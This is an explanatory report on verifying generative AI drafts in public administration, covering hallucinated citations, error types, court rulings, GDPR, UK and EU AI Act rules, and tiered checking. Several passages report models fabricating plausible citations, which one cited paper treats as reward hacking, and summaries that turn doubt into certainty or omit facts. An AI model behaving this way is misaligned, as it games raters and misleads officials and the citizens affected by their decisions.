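# Human review and verification of generative AI output in public administration

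## What generative AI gets wrong, and why it matters in official work

Generative AI is software that produces new text or other content in response to a request. In public administration, the term mostly refers to large language models, which power ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and the in-house assistants that some ministries and municipalities now run. Officials use them to draft letters and reports, summarise meetings, interviews and case files, and prepare papers that others will use to make decisions. Some of the output is wrong, and the errors usually appear in well-written text. The usual safeguard is human review, in which an official compares the text with its sources, corrects it and takes responsibility for it before it goes out or enters a file.

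### How widely officials use these tools

*The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* (Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues, 2026) is a detailed study from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Published in June 2026, it draws on 31 interviews held from March to November 2025 in eight administrations, including the cities of Copenhagen and Helsinki, Italy's social security institute and the Norwegian welfare administration. The researchers chose people with experience of generative AI, so the study shows how officials use the tools but not how many do.

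Interviewees described using generative AI to draft briefs and emails, condense long documents and search through files, often against a deadline. They knew that the output needed checking, and they worried about relying on it. One data scientist had become "very dependent on it, more so than I'd like to admit". Much of the use happens without approval, which the researchers call shadow use. Some administrations offer no official tool, or offer one that staff find weaker than the commercial product they can use on their own account, and the rules on commercial tools are often missing or unclear. One interviewee suspected that this "grey area use" was "very significant".

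Surveys give imperfect estimates of how many public servants use AI. Mikalef and colleagues cite a Joint Research Centre survey from early 2024 in which 30% of public managers already used ChatGPT or a similar tool and another 44% planned to. Euronews (2026) put use at 74%, based on a Google-sponsored poll of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. In Canada, KPMG (2025) found that 48% of 349 public servants used AI tools for work, half of them publicly available ones. Boucher, Tangi and colleagues, in *GenAI in the shadows*, surveyed public managers in seven EU countries and concluded that adoption can bypass the organisation altogether. Reviewers therefore cannot count on AI-generated text being labelled. Some drafts presented as a colleague's own work will be partly generated, and the colleague may have reasons for not saying so.

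### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train it on an enormous quantity of text until it can estimate well how likely each possible token is to come next, given the text so far. To write, the software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, repeating this a hundred or more times for a paragraph. The procedure has no step for checking whether a sentence is true unless somebody has added one.

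Much of what generative AI produces is true, because its training text contained many true statements and the model reproduces their patterns. It can go wrong when it has learned a pattern but lacks the fact to go with it. For example, journal references follow a standard format of surnames, year, title and volume number, so a model can produce a convincing reference to an article that nobody wrote. This is called hallucination, which means content presented as fact that neither the model's source material nor the world supports. In a colleague's draft, vague or clumsy wording often shows where the writer was unsure. Generated text rarely offers this clue, because the same process produces true and false sentences with equal polish.

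Later training may add to the problem. Developers tune models on ratings of their answers, and *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that a fabricated citation looks as well supported as a real one to a rater who does not check it. Most raters do not check, because checking takes a lot of work. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), which presents a test of factual reliability, similarly criticizes most of the tests developers use to compare models for rewarding a guess over an admission of ignorance.

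Giving a model source text helps, and many tools do this by attaching documents or searching the web first, but the model still writes in the same way. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for the bibliographic details of 931 real papers. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Models also have difficulty with long documents. In *MÖVE*, a set of tests for the German public sector, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) measured how far the text supplied to a model supported its answers. The average score was 0.76 on short passages and 0.54 on legal texts of about 5,500 words. They treat the measure as coarse because it marks down correct paraphrases, and many of their 39 models were small or old, but the gap is still worth remembering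 when the source is long.

### The errors a reviewer must look for

All the examples in this table are invented.

| Error | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated citation | A reference to a work that does not exist | A transport report cites "Lindqvist and Moore (2021), *Rural Bus Use after Fare Reform*"; nobody wrote such a paper. |
| Misattributed citation | A real work with the wrong author, journal, court, date or number | The draft credits a real audit report of 2019 to the wrong ministry and dates it 2022. |
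| Unsupporting citation | A real work that does not say what the draft cites it for | The draft cites a study of school meals for better exam results; the study measured attendance. |
| Wrong figure | A number that differs from the source | The source table has 1,430 applications, the draft 1,340. |
| Invented event | Something that did not happen | The minutes record a vote; the committee only discussed the item. |
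| Omission | Something material in the source that the summary leaves out | A tenant said that the heating had failed twice; the interview summary leaves this out. |
| Shift of emphasis | True statements in misleading proportion | Nine of ten complaints concerned waiting times; the summary dwells on the one about parking. |
| Shift of certainty | A doubt that hardens or a firm statement that softens | A doctor wrote "may be able to work by spring"; the summary has "will return to work in spring". |

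The citation errors that people tend to lump together as "fake references" need different checks, as Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* also stresses in its own classification of errors in court filings. A search for the title usually exposes a fabricated citation within a minute. A misattributed citation passes that search because the work exists. An unsupporting citation passes even a check of author, title and year, so only somebody who opens the work will notice the error.

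Misattribution can also be hard to spot. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, asked models without web search to supply a missing reference for each of 69 passages from medical papers. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, the journal was right in 97.1% of cases, but the author list was right in only 51.7%. The incorrect lists typically had the right first author and invented co-authors. A reviewer who checked only the first author's surname and the journal would miss most of these errors.

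Errors in summaries are even harder to notice. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that most errors were small inaccuracies, such as a wrong date or events in the wrong order, or inferences that the patient's record did not support. Few were wholesale inventions. Karl Hopkins, a British practitioner with a background in policing and safeguarding, worries most about changes of tone. In *When AI writes the first draft, public bodies still own the record*, he describes summaries that smooth over a speaker's hesitation or turn uncertainty into confident administrative language, and warns that a record can become misleading even when nothing in it is factually wrong.

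How much an error matters depends on how the document will be used. An error is material if it could change a decision, a finding or a person's treatment. Writing 1,340 instead of 1,430 may be harmless in a background paragraph but material in a formula that distributes grants, so a reviewer who does not know what the document is for cannot tell which errors are material.

### Verification, review and sign-off

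In offices, "checking" can mean several separate acts. Verification means comparing a statement with the source that would show whether it is true. For example, a reviewer looks up the figure 1,340 in the source table and finds 1,430. Review, which includes verification, means judging whether a text is accurate, complete, fair and fit for its purpose. Sign-off is the recorded act by which a named official takes responsibility for the document.

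Omissions show the difference most clearly. A reviewer can verify every sentence in the summary of the tenant's interview and still not notice that it leaves out the failed heating. To find the omission, the reviewer has to start from the interview and ask what the summary should include. This takes longer than checking each statement, and a hurried official drops it first.

Sign-off also does not prove that either of the other acts took place. Many AI policies promise a "human in the loop", meaning that a person must act on the output before it takes effect, and clicking "approve" is enough to meet that requirement. An IT specialist told the Joint Research Centre's interviewers that the administration assures citizens that "humans always review AI outputs". The value of that assurance depends on what the reviewers do, and they have a motive to do little. Mikalef and colleagues list the effort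 of human checking among the factors that conflict with expected efficiency gains once an administration rolls the tools out to its staff. In *People Survey 2025*, Dunton (2026) reports that a quarter of the United Kingdom civil servants who answered a staff survey said that AI saved them at least an hour a week. Thoroughly verifying a few summaries could use up that hour.

### Why the same error weighs more in a public body

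Private firms also circulate summaries with mistakes in them. Several features of public administration raise the stakes.

A public body usually has to give reasons for its decisions. If those reasons include an event that never happened, the decision can be challenged, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. The body also keeps an administrative record of what it decided, on what evidence and why. Later caseworkers, other agencies, auditors and appeal boards work from that record for years. Few of them can ask the author what a sentence meant, and if a model wrote it, there may be nobody who had a meaning in mind.

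People affected by errors in official work cannot go elsewhere. A customer who gets nonsense from a shop's chatbot can buy from another shop, but only one authority pays a disability benefit. Hopkins recalls Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal and Australia's Robodebt programme, neither of which involved generative AI, as cases where an account produced by a system gained official authority before anyone had properly questioned it. The person affected then has to disprove that account, often without being able to find out how it was produced.

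As Hopkins puts it, a supplier cannot carry a public duty. When a court or an ombudsman asks why a letter contains a false statement, the public body can explain that software wrote it, but the body and the official who signed the letter are still responsible.

### How an error travels through the record

In a hypothetical case, a municipality has to decide whether Mrs Berg, who is 81, should get a stairlift. At a meeting, her daughter says, "I think she manages the stairs on good days, but I haven't been there much since March." A language model summarises a recording of the meeting, and its summary includes the sentence "The family confirms that Mrs Berg manages the stairs."

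Of the officials who will handle the case, only the caseworker who led the meeting heard the daughter speak. She reads the summary that afternoon, with two more meetings to write up. She remembers that the daughter talked about the stairs and sounded fairly positive. The sentence fits her memory, so she accepts it.

A week later, a colleague who was not at the meeting updates the case file: "Manages stairs independently (confirmed by family, 12 May)." He added "independently" himself and would consider that tidying up. The model's sentence he worked from has a date and a source, which officials learn to look for. His own entry no longer shows that a model chose the wording.

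In June an occupational therapist writes an assessment report from the file. She finds the point about the stairs in both the summary and the case note and treats this as confirmation, although both go back to the same generated sentence. In her report she writes, "Mobility indoors: no need for support identified." This general finding no longer mentions the stairs or the family, so a reader who wanted to check it would not know whom to ask.

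The official who decides the application sees a report signed by a qualified professional and has no particular reason to doubt it. The letter to Mrs Berg reads: "You are able to move about your home without help. We therefore refuse your application."

The model made only the first of these changes, and people made the rest by shortening the file as they always have. A careless human minute-taker could have started the same chain. But generated summaries reach the file in greater numbers, and they already look finished. Hopkins observes that once staff have accepted a summary, the next reviewer tends to start from it rather than going back to the source.

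*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) tested whether an unsupported diagnosis added to hospital notes by one model would carry over into another model's summary. For each of 300 hospital admissions, a model rewrote a passage of the notes in two versions, one of which added a cautious mention of a possible diagnosis that the record did not contain. Another model then summarised the patient's stay from each version. With the main model under test, the added diagnosis appeared in 24.6% of summaries when it often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it does not. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. The standard quality scores for the summaries showed no detectable change, so an office that monitored only those scores would not have detected the problem.

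A clinician on the team then read 24 pairs of summaries and judged 14 of the planted statements to be truly unsupported. Seven of the 14 had carried over into the later summary, and five of those seven seemed likely to lead to needless tests or a change in the patient's care. Reassuringly, the later summaries nearly always kept the word "possible" or a similar word, and at most 0.6% turned the planted diagnosis into a confirmed one. The experiment gives good evidence that unsupported statements survive from one document to the next, but little evidence that models state them with more certainty, as happened to the daughter's "I think". It covered only a single step and used openly available models and artificial errors.

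Liu and colleagues also added whole AI-written summaries to the record. These made later summaries slightly but consistently worse, while copied human text of the same length mostly did not. The effect disappeared when the model only reworded the human notes, which suggests that the content of the generated summaries caused it rather than their style.

### Fewer errors than in 2023, and why they still need checking

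Current models err less often than those of 2023. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* repeats figures from Walters and Wilder, who found in 2023 that 55% of the references GPT-3.5 produced for academic queries were fabricated, as were 18% of those from its successor, GPT-4. In August 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reported that a new ChatGPT model had cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with the model it replaced, on three sets of deliberately difficult prompts. Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in 55.4% of answers across the 26 models they tested, and in 35.3% of answers from the five released in 2026. The tests differ too much to compare this last figure with GPT-4's 18%. Topaz and colleagues gave the models no web search, and 50 of their 69 passages had been published with a fabricated reference, so a fitting real paper may have been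 hard to find.

Progress is still uneven. Princeton CITP reports that hallucination rates on legal material have not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, the model with the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2%, declined to answer about half the time. Declining to answer is useful in a research assistant, but only two of the 26 models did so to any real extent.

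Fabricated references have meanwhile become more common in published biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes an audit of nearly 2.5 million papers. The audit found a reference to a non-existent paper in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023 and in one of every 277 from the first weeks of 2026. It does not prove that AI produced all of these references, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) mentions paper mills and deliberate manipulation as other possible causes. Still, the most likely explanation is that AI use has grown faster than its error rates have fallen.

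Even when a model becomes more accurate, an office can issue more faulty reports if it also produces more reports overall. Suppose a model gets one statement in a hundred wrong and each report contains fifty statements. If the errors are independent, about 40% of reports will contain at least one. If the error rate falls by 60%, about 18% still will. An office that increases its output from 100 such reports a year to 300 over the same period will go from about 40 faulty reports a year to about 55.

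The errors that remain may also be harder to find. An official who has read fifty clean summaries in a row expects the next one to be clean, which feeds automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without the checking one would otherwise do. The number of errors that get through depends on both the error rate and the catch rate, the share of errors that reviewers find. If a model makes 100 errors and reviewers catch 80% of them, 20 get through. If a better model makes 50 and its reviewers, used to good drafts, catch only 60%, 20 still get through.

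## What the law requires of officials who rely on generated text

On 19 August 2026, in *Hennepin County v. HHS*, a federal judge in Washington, D.C. blocked new rules for US government grants. The documents announcing the rules cited several studies that appear not to exist. The judge ruled under ordinary administrative law, which applies whether or not anyone involved used AI.

### Hennepin County v. HHS

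Since 2010 the US Congress has paid for local programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy, and it provided $101 million for 2026. Most of the grant money must go to repeating programmes that rigorous evaluation has shown to work. In June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two calls for applications with new conditions. Grant holders would have to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health. That same week, HHS cancelled the existing grants of more than 50 programmes (Langreo, 2026, *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program*). Two counties and two non-profits sued.

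Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's action if it is "arbitrary and capricious". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), written by Judge Christopher Cooper, gives the usual test. An agency fails it if it relies on factors that Congress did not intend, ignores an important aspect of the problem, gives an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it, or makes a decision too implausible to be explained by expertise or a difference of view. The judge may not substitute his judgement for the agency's. He asks whether the action is reasonable and reasonably explained.

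Courts apply the test this way partly because judges cannot redo the work of experts. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, observes that when American courts review the substance of a decision, they often ask whether it is plausible rather than whether it is correct. A court can therefore uphold a decision that rests on a weak reading of a real study. A fabricated citation is much easier to challenge, because checking whether a journal published an article requires no training in public health.

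Courts also consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all the programmes would have to address abstinence or body literacy. The judge replied that this might be sensible, but that it came from counsel and not from the agency. The same rule would stop an agency from defending a decision with real studies that its lawyers found after somebody exposed the invented ones. The agency would have to decide again on proper evidence.

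On page 46 of the 61-page opinion, the judge wrote that the calls for applications cite studies on body literacy that appear either not to exist or not to support the statements they are cited for, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". According to a declaration by Kate Talmor, which the plaintiffs filed, five of the seven articles cited could not be found as cited. Two of the five appeared to be completely made up. The other three had not appeared in the journals named, though articles with similar titles had appeared in different journals.

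In the passage, the judge said that the errors looked like those AI typically makes, but he did not find that HHS had used AI. The count came from the plaintiffs, and HHS had barely responded to them on the merits, telling the court that a full discussion was not possible in such an urgent proceeding. HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared For Now After Judge Finds HHS Used Fake Sources* (2026) nevertheless reports a finding in its headline and attributes the count to the judge. An official who cites the case from a news report could easily overstate it in the same way.

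The citations were only one of several grounds for the ruling. The judge found that HHS had left terms such as "gender ideology" and the "normalization" of sexual activity too vague for applicants to know what to do, had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence teaching everywhere, and had not acknowledged how far it was departing from its earlier policy. Even on body literacy, he had evidence besides the citations, including HHS's own remark about a "near absence" of teaching standards for it. He would probably have blocked the policy even if all seven references had been correct. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires courts to consider whether an error did any harm, so a court might not overturn a decision because of a fabricated citation in a background paragraph if the decision stands without it.

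The ruling is also provisional. In *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Cooper (2026) barred HHS from implementing the policy "pending a final ruling on the merits" and noted that HHS could appeal. He did not restore the cancelled grants because it was unclear whether his court had the power to restore them. The plaintiffs asked the court on 2 September to hold funds, and HHS responded on 11 September. Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to 16 September, shows neither a ruling on that request nor an appeal.

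### An Indian tax assessment

India's Bombay High Court went further in October 2025. In *KMG Wires v. National Faceless Assessment Centre*, it quashed an income tax assessment because the officer had relied on three court decisions that did not exist. The judges remarked that in an age of AI people tend to trust the results a system gives them, and that an officer with quasi-judicial functions must cross-check such results before using them. The officer had also overlooked a supplier's reply to the tax authority's questions, so here too the invented material was not the only fault. The court sent the case back for a fresh assessment.

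The invented decisions mattered more here than the invented studies did in *Hennepin*. The officer had used the decisions as legal authority for adding to one company's taxable income, and the company could identify the exact step in the officer's reasoning that they supported. Officials who draft individual decisions should expect this kind of challenge, since the person affected has a strong reason to look up each precedent.

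Neither court needed a special rule on AI. Officials had issued the documents in both cases, and neither outcome depended on whether a human had taken part. Human involvement matters more under European and British data protection law, which gives people additional rights if a machine has effectively made the decision.

### An official who reads a summary before deciding

In a simpler version of Mrs Berg's case, the official who decides her stairlift application reads the generated summary herself, including the false sentence about the family and the stairs. The recording is in the file, but she does not open it. She considers the criteria for a stairlift, refuses the application and signs the letter.

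In everyday terms, a person made this decision, because she read something, thought about it and could have decided otherwise. But everything she knew about the meeting came from the model.

### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a disabled person a stairlift would normally count. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including health data. The law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions* that the EU's highest court reads the article as a prohibition in principle,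 so Mrs Berg would not have to invoke it first.

Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 prevent an office from getting around the word "solely" just by having somebody click "approve". Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data. The official in the example has the authority and, presumably, the competence, but she has looked only at what the summary included.

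The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, since it only supplied the score and the bank decided on the loan.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to extracts in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the court relied on the fact that a poor score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It feared that companies could get round Article 22 of the GDPR if the law treated the score as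 only a preparatory act. The law firm TLT, in *SCHUFA case CJEU rules on scope of Article 22*, adds a practical reason. The customer has a right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but the bank does not know how SCHUFA, the credit agency, produces the score. Without this ruling, SCHUFA would not have had to explain it either.

It is uncertain whether the ruling covers Mrs Berg's summary. One argument for applying it is that everything the official knew about the meeting came from the summary, and the false sentence may have decided the outcome. Calling the summary preparatory would not be enough to avoid the ruling, since SCHUFA made that argument and lost.

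But a credit score points towards a result, whereas an ordinary summary leaves the official to apply the criteria. The gap in protection is also smaller when one municipality both runs the tool and makes the decision, because Mrs Berg can direct all her questions to it. A court would probably treat a plain summary as material for a human decision, but this is harder to argue if the tool ends its summaries with a line such as "criteria not met" and officials nearly always follow it. An office can count how often its officials depart from such a line, and if they almost never do, it should assume that Article 22 may apply.

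### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new provisions, which have been in force since February 2026. A decision now counts as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Whoever assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person). Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement is or is not meaningful.

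The new wording makes the quality of the human's work part of the statute but does not define how much work is enough. The official in the example applied the criteria herself, and the summary did not rate Mrs Berg, so the official's involvement was probably meaningful. That could change if she had two minutes for each case, could not open the recording, or knew that her manager expected her to accept whatever the summary implied. Her signature on the letter would look the same in both situations, so a public body that wants to rely on this test needs evidence of how its officials work.

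For ordinary personal data, the Act is more permissive than the EU's version. A body may automate a significant decision if it informs the person, lets them comment on and contest the decision, and provides human intervention on request. For sensitive data, it generally needs explicit consent, or a basis in law together with a substantial public interest. Mrs Berg's difficulty with the stairs is health information, which is sensitive, so a social care office falls under the stricter rules if its human involvement turns out to be nominal.

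Data protection law applies to the summary even if the official's involvement is meaningful. Personal data must be accurate, and Mrs Berg can ask the municipality to correct a false statement about her, no matter who decided on the stairlift.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems as products and sets the strictest duties for those it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The article also covers automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly where the system provides information or recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence,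 training, authority and support.

The EU AI Act's duties for the high-risk uses listed in its Annex III do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027. Until then, an official who cites Article 14 in an internal policy is describing good practice or a future duty. Annex III covers many uses in public administration, including systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits and services or to help examine asylum applications.

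The Act may not apply to Mrs Berg's summary. It classifies a system by what the developer intends it to do, and a general writing assistant is not intended to evaluate eligibility for stairlifts. Article 6(3) also exempts systems that would otherwise be high-risk but pose no significant risk of harm, for instance because they do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. This exemption can cover a system that only performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The Act's recitals give indexing, searching, text processing and document translation as examples.

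The recitals justify the exemption for preparatory tasks because the system's output has very little impact on the assessment that follows. A developer could argue that summarising a meeting is preparatory because it is text processing, but this justification only covers a summary that helps an official find the right minute of a recording, not one she reads instead of the recording, as happened in Mrs Berg's case. A system that profiles people cannot use the exemption, so a tool that also rated Mrs Berg's mobility would lose it.

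A developer who relies on the exemption must document the reasons before putting the system on the market, when nobody knows yet whether officials will use the summaries as an index or as a substitute for the source. A municipality should therefore ask the supplier what use the classification is based on and check whether its own staff use the summaries that way.

### The legal opinion on the Home Office's asylum tools

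In the United Kingdom, the Home Office, the interior ministry, uses one generative AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search its information on applicants' countries of origin. In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, published a legal opinion on these tools by the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which EIN summarises in *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*. The barristers stress that both tools write new text for the caseworker rather than only organising existing documents, and may "filter out" crucial information in the process.

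Most of the barristers' argument rests on general public law. A British public body must take reasonable steps to inform itself before it decides, which is known as the *Tameside* duty after a 1970s case. The barristers argue that the Home Office may have had to investigate the tools with particular care before using them on real claims. They say it should have examined the tools' accuracy, their effect on the quality of decisions and the risk of discrimination, and considered whether a method without AI would save as much time. The argument is weakened because courts usually let the public body decide how far to inquire, unless its choice was irrational, and the Home Office did run pilots. However, those pilots found that 9% of the interview summaries were flawed, so a judge might well ask what the Home Office did about the flaws.

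The barristers also see "a significant risk" that caseworkers who rely on summaries will overlook evidence that the law requires them to consider. The Home Office could reply that decision-makers have always used summaries. In 2005, in a case brought by the National Association of Health Stores, the Court of Appeal accepted that a minister need not personally read everything officials have collected, but must know enough to make an informed judgement. On that reasoning, relying on a generated summary is not unlawful in itself, but a decision is open to legal challenge if the summary omitted something the caseworker had to consider.

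A false statement in a summary can also make a decision unlawful as a material error of fact. The Court of Appeal set out the conditions in *E v Home Secretary*, a 2004 asylum case. The mistake must concern an established fact that can be objectively verified. The applicant must not be responsible for it, and it must have played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one. Suppose an applicant said in the interview that the police had detained him twice, but the summary records only one detention. The transcript proves the error, and the applicant did not cause it. If the caseworker then rejected the claim partly because one detention seemed too little to show persecution, the conditions appear to be met. This is probably the most promising ground for an individual applicant, because the court need not make a general finding about the tool.

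Applicants can use that ground only if they discover the mistake. The barristers say that the Home Office neither tells applicants about the tools nor shows them the summaries. They argue that fairness requires it to do both, because applicants are well placed to correct accounts of their own interviews.

They also raise equality law, because the Home Office has published no assessment of how the tools affect different groups. In 2020 the Court of Appeal set a precedent when it found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The Home Office may, however, have made an assessment without publishing it.

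The government's answer is that the tools assist caseworkers, who still decide each claim. This is a serious answer to the charge of automated decision-making, because a caseworker who reads the interview transcript and uses the summary to navigate it is meaningfully involved by any of the tests above. It is a much weaker answer to the arguments about overlooked evidence and errors of fact, because courts developed the rules on both for decisions by humans. A caseworker who overlooks a second detention has made a mistake in law whether a model or a colleague wrote the summary.

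The answer also depends on what caseworkers do with the summaries. *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for Parliament by Alsherif and Deen (2026), says the Home Office does not require caseworkers to verify the output against the original material, so the quality of oversight depends on each caseworker. It adds that a human signature at the end does not help if the tool has already shaped what the human saw. Alsherif works for the Open Rights Group and the briefing calls for the Home Office to suspend both tools, so it presents one side of the dispute. The briefing also reports that the Home Office, in reply to a parliamentary question, referred to the pilots when explaining why it had not followed the principles of the government's AI Playbook, which include meaningful human control at the right stages.

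The opinion is legal advice that a campaigning group paid for, and it does not bind any court. The Home Office could greatly weaken the opinion's argument by requiring caseworkers to read the transcript before refusing a claim, though that would take up some of the time the summaries are meant to save.

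## Deciding how much checking a document needs

The amount of checking has to vary between documents, and the official responsible should decide it before anyone starts drafting. Verifying every statement in every generated email would take more time than the software saves, but an office that gave every document only a quick read would sooner or later send out a refusal like Mrs Berg's. It is harder to decide well once a polished draft exists, because the deadline is closer, the source may be in another office, and the author wants the text to be right.

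### Four questions to ask before drafting

A reviewer should start with what people will use the document for, because that determines which errors are material. A wrong date in a note about a staff outing can be corrected with a phone call, but in a decision letter it may cause the recipient to lose the right to appeal. It also helps to consider where the text will go next, since officials often copy from each other's documents.

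The next question is whether the office could undo the harm from an error. The right to appeal does not guarantee this, although officials often assume it does. An appeal helps only people who notice the error, know that they can challenge it and manage to do so in time. Even a successful appeal does not undo the harm suffered while waiting. If Mrs Berg wins her stairlift in December, for example, she will have climbed the stairs without it since June.

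A later reader may catch an error the reviewer misses if that reader knows the facts and has a reason to look. People who attended a meeting will usually object if the minutes are wrong. The occupational therapist in Mrs Berg's case had not attended, and nobody showed the summary to the daughter, who would have spotted the error at once.

The final consideration is whether the reviewer has the source. An office that deletes its recordings after a week cannot check a summary against them later. When a model answers from its training rather than from documents the user supplied, the reviewer has to find a source. Staff often rely on their own knowledge instead. Interviewees in the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) trusted the assistant most on familiar material, because they could judge its output against what they already knew. This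 catches gross errors, but it can miss a false statement that fits what the reviewer remembers, as happened when Mrs Berg's caseworker checked the summary against her own memory.

The answers lead to a level of check:

1. If the source is not at hand, nobody should generate the factual parts of the document.
2. If no error in the document could change a decision, a finding or a person's treatment, the author reads it through once before sending it.
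3. If an error could do so, but a later reader would notice in time to put it right, the author verifies every factual statement against the source and then goes through the source for omissions.
4. If an error could do so, and the harm would be hard to undo or no later reader would notice, a second person repeats that check from the sources.
5. If the document gives the findings and reasons for a decision about somebody's rights, the official who decides writes those parts without AI.

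### Four documents sorted

| Document | Use | Can the office undo the harm? | Would a later reader notice? | Is the source at hand? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal email arranging a meeting | Organising work | Yes, with another email | Yes, the recipients know the matter | Yes | One read by the author: names, dates, attachments, promises |
| Ministerial briefing | A minister decides or speaks in public on the strength of it | Partly | Rarely | Usually | Every factual statement and omissions, by the author and then by a colleague |
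| Published evidence review | Other officials and researchers cite it for years | Partly, since corrections do not reach everyone | Some would, after publication | Only if the author has every cited work | The same, with both people opening every work cited |
| Benefit refusal letter | Decides a person's income | Often not | The claimant might, but then has to appeal | Yes, in the case file | The official writes the findings and reasons; a colleague checks them against the file |

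Most internal email needs only the level of checking shown in the table. An email needs a higher level if the author promises something in it or somebody saves it to a case file. If a colleague pastes a paragraph from an email into a briefing, that colleague has to recognise that the paragraph now needs the same check as the rest of the briefing.

Briefings are difficult mainly because of time. A minister's office may ask at noon for five pages by four o'clock, and a model can write them in a minute. But if the author has time to verify only fifteen statements, the briefing should contain only those fifteen, because the minister cannot tell which unverified statements are false. A shorter briefing is usually welcome anyway.

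For an evidence review, a model can reasonably help describe studies the author has read, but it should not choose the studies or supply the references. The citations in the *Hennepin* grant rules show how badly references can go wrong.

The refusal letter is the only one of the four documents whose core nobody should draft with AI, even with the whole file at hand. A model asked to justify a refusal can produce plausible reasons that the official never had. She may find them sensible, sign the letter, and later be unable to say which ones she considered before deciding. Checking each sentence against the file would not reveal this, since every sentence could be true.

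A fair objection to this rule is that caseworkers write many letters, some of them badly, and claimants deserve to understand why they have lost their money. An office can get much of the tool's benefit by having the caseworker write her findings and reasons first, then using the tool to put them into plainer language. She then compares the two versions sentence by sentence, in case the rewording has turned a doubt into a certainty. Text that is the same for everyone, such as the appeal deadline, belongs in a fixed template.

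The ban on generated findings should also cover an expert's assessment, which is worth having only because the expert made it, and an account of an unrecorded home visit.

### What governments tell their staff

Governments generally tell staff to check AI-generated text. They differ on which documents staff may generate, who checks them and whether readers must be told that AI was used.

The most specific rules are in *Updated Interim Generative AI Access and Usage Guidance* (Woods, 2025), a memo from the chief information officer of the US state of Oregon to its executive agencies. Under these rules, staff must never use an output without human review, assume that it is accurate or rely on it as their only source. They must also never use an output to make a final decision or impersonate anyone, and they must never issue an official statement, such as a policy or regulation, that consists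 entirely of generated text. A qualified person whose seniority matches the importance of the content must vet an output before anyone circulates it or acts on it. For large batches, an expert may vet a sample.

Woods also sorts documents by how widely they circulate and by how much of the text AI wrote, from under 25% to entirely copied and pasted. Some combinations need a supervisor's approval. Circulation is sensible to consider, but the share of generated text is a poor guide to risk. Mrs Berg's letter could be 95% human-written and still depend on one generated sentence. The share is also hard to judge, because after two rounds of editing nobody can tell whether a draft is 40% or 60% AI.

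In Canada, the Government of British Columbia's *How to review generative AI outputs* gives more help to someone checking a draft. It lists the details to verify: names of people, places and organisations; dates, numbers and statistics; references to laws, policies and procedures; and quotes and citations. Staff should use primary or authoritative sources and follow any links, which may be dead or lead to unrelated material. They should also look for contradictions within a long answer, internal information carried over from the prompt, and missing groups or perspectives. However, the checklist is the same for an email and a regulation, and it never requires a second reader.

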